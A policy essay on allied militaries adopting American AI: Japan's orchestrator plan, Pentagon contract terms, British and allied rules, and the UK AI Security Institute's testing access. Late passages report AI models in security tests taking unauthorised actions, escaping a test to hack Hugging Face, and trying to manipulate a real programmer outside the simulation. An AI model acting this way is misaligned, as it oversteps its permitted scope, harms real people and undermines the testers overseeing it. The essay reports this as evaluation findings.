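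Sputnik's *日媒：日本考虑在自卫队中使用美国AI系统* (2026) relays the Nikkei report in Chinese. Sputnik is Russian state media, but its account agrees with later Japanese reports. A defence official told Nikkei that, under the plan, a Japanese AI model would divide work among the American systems. Japan would run these systems in data centres on its own soil and hoped eventually to replace them with Japanese ones, to reduce the chance of foreign companies obtaining its secrets.

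Five days later, Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Use of Domestic AI in SDF Command System* (2026) described a similar plan, with domestic AI at the core and links to advanced American AI. The government also wants the plan to improve Japanese and American forces' ability to respond together.

The ministry's August budget request proposes three projects to carry this out. The first is a system that would combine data and help choose targets for the Joint Operations Command, the headquarters that directs all three services. The ministry wants to build it quickly from existing foreign technology while strengthening Japanese technology. The second is a high-security "sovereign cloud". The third, the "AI Orchestrator", would manage several AI models and choose one for each task based on the task's difficulty and secrecy.

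For example, if an officer asked for a summary of Chinese news reports about a naval exercise, the orchestrator could send the request to the best American model available, because the material is public. A question about how much fuel is left at a base on Okinawa is secret but easy, so a Japanese model on the sovereign cloud could answer it. For a question that is both hard and secret, such as how to defend several islands with too few interceptors, officers would have to accept a weaker answer from a model Japan controls or give the details to a foreign one.

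If Washington cut foreigners off from a model again, as it did in June 2026, the orchestrator could send the work to another. This is better protection than Britain has described for its own system. The model that assigns tasks doesn't have to be the best in the world, so a Japanese company could realistically provide it. Replacing Maven later would be much harder than replacing a model, for the reasons Britain gave for staying with Palantir.

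Japan is supporting its own AI developers. Since 2024 the economy ministry's GENIAC programme has helped Japanese companies, including the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, pay for the computing power to train models. In late November the government was preparing to set the goal of becoming the leading AI nation after the US and China, according to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). Defence money also goes to Japanese firms. In January the defence ministry hired NTT Data to build a prototype satellite that uses AI to process other satellites' data in orbit and pass it to the units that fire weapons, according to the ministry's *戦術AI衛星の実証の進捗状況について* (2026).

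On 27 November the ministry published a Defence AI Vision. The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026) reports that the Vision calls for interoperability with allies and for avoiding dependence on one vendor, while keeping humans responsible for command. Using both Palantir and Anduril would avoid dependence on one vendor, but a single American export order could apply to both.

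### Hedging or moving closer?

Those who see Japan as hedging can point to GCAP, the sovereign cloud and the new export rules. Reuters' *Rattled by Trump, US allies eye Japan's biggest arms opening since WW2* (2026) found buyers from Warsaw to Manila interested in Japanese weapons as President Trump wavered on American commitments. A government fully confident in American supply would have less reason to fund a model that can redirect work away from American ones.

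But the threat from China is growing, and Japan can't wait until 2035 to meet it. By the ministry's count, Chinese carriers entered the Pacific five times in 2025, up from two in 2022, and their aircraft took off and landed there about 1,460 times, up from about 320. Japan is considering a commitment in its next defence strategy to work with the US to build up the forces it needs to stop an attack, according to Japan Today's *Japan eyes stronger denial capabilities with U.S. under defense policy*. The 2027 budget request includes more F-35s and about ¥292 billion for 17 American MQ-9B surveillance drones. The drone request is larger than the ¥234 billion for GCAP, although the ministry may still add to both.

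The war with Iran seems to have strengthened the case for American command software. Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) reports that the ministry studied the war and concluded in September that the SDF must keep up with the speed of American decisions. If an American headquarters proposes a target within minutes and its Japanese counterpart needs an hour to check it, the Japanese commander can either approve it unchecked or let the Americans go ahead alone. No contract or export rule forces Japan to buy Maven, but this problem gives it a strong reason to. The Pentagon is also asking for more than $2 billion to bring its scattered command software together on "a single pane of glass", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). That would make it harder for allies to work around the Pentagon's choice of software.

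Each reading is right about a different part of Japan's forces. Japan is hedging with its next fighter, which it has years to build, and moving closer to the US on the command system it wants soon. It is trying to do both by planning to run a Japanese model on top of American software, which is sensible if the model and the software arrive together.

*Japan's FY 2027 defence budget request targets AI, unmanned, stand-off capabilities* (Nishanth P and Sankar) reports that the defence ministry has not yet priced programmes that depend on the three national security documents it is revising by the end of 2026. These include the joint command's new system and the orchestrator. If money runs short, the orchestrator is easier to postpone, because commanders could use Maven without it. Japanese software added later would then have to fit around Maven.

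## Whose safety rules apply when allied forces use American AI

Japan's defence ministry wants people to stay responsible for command even if its officers use software from Palantir or Anduril. Both companies supply the Pentagon, which loosened its limits on military AI in January 2026. An ally that buys from them has to decide which limits its own forces will follow and work out whether it can enforce them on a system that an American company builds and updates.

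### Hegseth's January memo

Pete Hegseth set out the new approach in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memo to senior commanders dated 9 January. He wanted an "AI-first" force, and told commanders that "speed wins" and that they should treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people in charge of it intend. If engineers train a model by rewarding it for each missile launcher it finds, without penalising false alarms, it may learn to mark doubtful shapes as launchers. Hegseth thinks waiting for engineers to remove every such fault is more dangerous than using the system now. This view has some merit, since older models also make mistakes, often more of them, and an enemy may not wait.

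Two of Hegseth's orders put that view into practice. The Pentagon's AI office must get new commercial models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that isn't in statute, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the things slowing the forces down. The board could therefore waive a test at a single meeting unless Congress has written it into law. Another US strategy, for warships and Marine units, makes the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The strategy also provides for an "AI War Council" that could approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance.

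Hegseth's third order gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Anthropic lost its Pentagon business for refusing this clause. Defense One (2026) explains that under the clause, an AI system has to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general.

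The standard wording was "not yet publicly released" when lawyers described the memo on the legal site LexBlog, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published it since. In October it issued contract templates for another of Trump's policies, which requires language models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has been more open. It proposed a clause giving the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI for any lawful government purpose, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). The law firm Wiley has since reported the final text in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

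Hegseth mentioned allies once, as a source of access, capabilities, investment and insights. He did not discuss whose limits should apply when allies use the same systems.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced on 28 February that it had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes parts of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI therefore accepted in substance the phrase that Anthropic had refused.

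OpenAI says it still prohibits the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. To enforce these limits, it runs the models only in the cloud, keeps control of its own safety filters, and has security-cleared engineers work alongside users.

The contract language on weapons is weaker than the limit it is supposed to protect. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always require a person to approve each strike. The clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing requirements.

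Keeping the models in the cloud is a stronger barrier, because a drone that has lost its connection can't use them. But the strategy for warships calls for language models that work when an enemy has jammed communications. To get those, the Navy would need either a different agreement with OpenAI or a different supplier.

OpenAI also says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so its limits would still apply if the government relaxed those laws and policies. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) examine that claim in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* and point to the words "consistent with applicable law". In the published text, only the weapons directive carries a date (25 January 2023). "Applicable" law ordinarily means the law in force when somebody acts, so a court could reasonably decide that the other references include later changes.

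Outsiders can't settle such points because OpenAI has published only extracts. The news site The Intercept sued for the contracts of four AI companies and received heavily redacted documents. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that these included an updated OpenAI contract in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then hours later told it to disregard that answer.

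Even if OpenAI is right, the draft shows what the Pentagon wanted. Toh and Mullins (2026) conclude in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the Pentagon's new deals with AI companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models.

### Lawful under American law

The laws mentioned in OpenAI's extracts are all American, including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. On 2 March the company announced extra wording barring the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". A US person is, roughly, a citizen or permanent resident, so the wording does not cover a teacher in Leeds who has never lived in America.

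American courts don't generally apply the Fourth Amendment to searches of foreigners abroad, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies target foreigners abroad to collect intelligence. A 2022 executive order set some limits on how American agencies collect foreigners' communications, but OpenAI's contract extracts don't mention it. OpenAI says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, can't use its service without a new agreement. Other military commands could still use the model to sort foreigners' messages if they had a lawful intelligence purpose. Anthropic's limit on surveillance also covered only Americans, so neither company's terms protected civilians in allied countries such as Britain.

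Allies are also bound by different laws of war. Britain, Australia and Japan have ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which sets detailed rules for protecting civilians, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The United States has ratified neither. If a targeting aid recommended cluster shells to stop a convoy, an American officer might lawfully follow the advice, but a British officer could not.

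The "any lawful use" clause is a term between the Pentagon and its suppliers, so it gives British troops no permission to do anything. They remain bound by British law wherever they serve.

### The allies' own rules

The British Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), requires staff to assess the ethical risks of an AI system throughout its life and send the riskiest projects to senior officials for approval. It sets working rules for applying five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. The directive binds the ministry's staff as an internal order, but Parliament did not pass it, so ministers can amend it at any time. It binds an American supplier only if officials write its requirements into the contract.

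*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence paper, sets out the British government's opposition to weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person doesn't have to approve every shot, and can sometimes exercise control by setting a system's limits in advance. The paper's example is a warship defending itself against hypersonic missiles, which may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each response. No court would directly enforce this policy, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I legally requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. That requirement covers weapons Britain buys from America as well as those it builds.

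Britain reaffirmed its position on 5 February 2026 at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. It was one of 35 countries, out of 85 present, that signed a declaration affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraging testing and risk assessment. Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine also signed. The United States and China did not, although the United States had endorsed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. None of these texts is legally binding.

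British practice can change while the policy stays the same, because "context-appropriate" allows widely varying degrees of human involvement. The army's Project Asgard cut the time between finding and striking a target to minutes or seconds. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike is involved, but has little time to notice a mistake.

NATO members, including the United States, adopted six principles for responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in ways its users did not intend. The principles are political commitments, and each member interprets them for its own forces.

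Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for AI in the equipment it researches and develops. Officials sort projects by how much the AI affects a weapon's destructive power, and high-risk projects go through legal and technical reviews. A project for a lethal weapon that works without human involvement can't pass. The guidelines are administrative rules with no statutory basis. Because they were written for development, it isn't clear that they cover a finished foreign product such as Maven.

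Australia's 2024 policy on AI in government does not cover the defence portfolio or the intelligence agencies. At a United Nations meeting in 2019, Australia described a "system of control" for weapons, in which people set limits at each stage from design to use. As in Britain, the binding part is the legal review of new weapons.

The EU's binding AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a Dutch company sells a translation model to both a hospital and the army, the Act covers the model because the hospital uses it. The Act does not cover a targeting aid that only the army uses. European governments therefore have no common legal minimum for military AI beyond the law of war.

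### A British unit with an American targeting aid

Suppose a British artillery unit in Estonia uses software that scans drone video, marks likely missile launchers, and drafts a recommendation for the officer who decides whether to fire. The software runs on an American data platform, which uses an American laboratory's model to weigh the evidence and write the draft.

The laboratory decides what the model will and won't do by choosing its training data, training it to refuse some requests and writing the terms of use. Britain can negotiate stricter terms than the Pentagon's, since the Pentagon's clause isn't part of a British contract. British testers can give the model thousands of cases and count its errors, but they usually can't inspect its training data or weights. An installed copy stays the same until somebody replaces it, but if the model runs on the laboratory's servers, the laboratory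 can change the filters around it overnight, as Anthropic did when it added a classifier to Fable. A unit using the model might notice only that the software had begun to refuse requests it used to answer.

The platform company decides how the model's output reaches the officer, including how certain the software must be before it puts a mark on the map. Suppose the ministry tests the software on 1,000 pictures of Estonian farmland with no launchers in them, and accepts a version that wrongly marks ten tractors as launchers. An update finds more real launchers but marks thirty tractors in the same pictures. An American command that worries most about missed launchers may prefer the update, but a British commander near a village may not.

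Ministers say Palantir can't change the British software without the ministry's consent, so the ministry should learn of a Palantir update before the unit does. To decide whether to consent, its testers would have to run the same 1,000 pictures again. If the Pentagon gets new models within 30 days, the testers may have to do this every few months to keep up with the version American forces use.

British officials control the last steps, deciding whether the software passes its legal review, which weapons it may suggest and who must approve a strike. The commander can order the unit to ignore any mark that a person has not checked against the video. These limits work even if the laboratory and the platform company do nothing, so they are the most dependable ones Britain has. They still require an officer with the time and information to disagree with the software.

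The British unit will also receive targets from outside its own system. If an American headquarters sends it a launcher's position through a shared network, the launcher may have been found by an American model tested under American rules. British testers may never have seen that model, and nobody has to tell them when the model changes. The British officer still has to decide lawfully whether to fire and can ask for the original picture, but if the launcher is about to move, it may be gone before the picture arrives.

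### The AI Security Institute's access

The AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, has Britain's main public expertise in testing frontier models. It looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in general-purpose models. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, for example, the institute found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step cyber attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The defence ministry remains responsible for approving military systems.

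No British law requires an American laboratory to show the institute a model. Stan notes that the leading laboratories have voluntarily allowed tests before release.

The June export order put that access in doubt. Its wording, quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, made no exception for government testers, and Chatham House notes that it shut out cyber defenders from partner countries. Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer, so the institute probably lost access for some of the eighteen days the controls lasted. However, public accounts of the order don't mention the institute, and British officials may have made a private arrangement. The institute was testing Mythos 5 by 25 July.

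The documented cut-off came in September, when Anthropic offered its next restricted model, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of American organisations and not to the institute. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official gave the reason as "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

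The effect depended on how the laboratories released each model. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report. The institute could presumably test these models after launch like any other customer, but it lost the chance to test them in the weeks before release, when a laboratory can most easily fix a fault. It could not test Mythos 5.1 at all.

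The official's account of a settled policy is hard to reconcile with what happened over the summer. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that the institute tested Mythos 5 even though only selected American organisations could use it. Anthropic may also have had its own reason for caution. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute's July tests of seven models found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 attempts to break into simulated company networks. Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, had tried to manipulate a real programmer outside the simulation. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened containment. But Anthropic's own caution would not explain why the White House made the same request of OpenAI.

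Washington reversed its position by 11 October. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Britain may have done better than it had in June because it was asking for less. Letting British specialists test models also helps the American companies.

The EU had less success. After months of talks, its cybersecurity agency had only just begun testing Mythos 5 and had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years is "unserious", Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute says in the same article.

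Britain could require access by law. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Narayan's plans in October instead concerned the duty of companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches.

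Parliament could require laboratories to submit models before selling them in Britain. A laboratory would then either comply, if Washington allowed it, or keep the model off the British market. The AI Security Institute also lists cooperation agreements with its Australian counterpart and with Germany, signed in May and June. Partners can share methods and staff time, and several governments asking together would be harder to refuse, but they would still have to ask American companies for the models.

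### How standards move between allies

Critics of the American approach worry that allies will import looser standards with the software. The Pentagon wants fewer limits, and AI laboratories have an incentive to build one military version for all their customers, designed to suit the largest. An ally that needs to keep pace with American updates will also feel pressure to shorten its own tests. These are reasons to expect a problem, but there is no well-documented case of an allied force relaxing a rule because an American supplier's product required it.

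US government pressure can also tighten the safety rules that allies work under. After the Commerce Department intervened in June, allies got a stricter version of Fable, which a British army programmer might have found less useful.

Allies can impose stricter rules on their own forces. Britain's ban on cluster munitions and its duty to review new weapons are law, and no contract with an American company can override them. The Pentagon has shown that a buyer can dictate terms to AI companies, but Britain's Ministry of Defence spends far less and so has far less leverage. It is much harder to establish whether allies enforce their rules on American suppliers. The ministry has not published its Palantir contract, so outsiders can't see whether it includes any of JSP 936, the ministry's policy on dependable AI. A published list of the tests that each update must pass would be good evidence,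 and officials could probably release one without revealing how the software finds targets.

The strongest direct evidence comes from allied testing, in which the British institute found faults that Anthropic needed to know about. Ticong reports that in a later Anthropic assessment, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, against roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour, and some of the improvement would probably have happened without the British findings, since the company was already reviewing its security testing. Because the evidence comes from a civilian body testing commercial models, it doesn't show that an ally could get the Pentagon to change a targeting system. Anthropic also kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, so British testers could not check the improvement when the company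 announced it.
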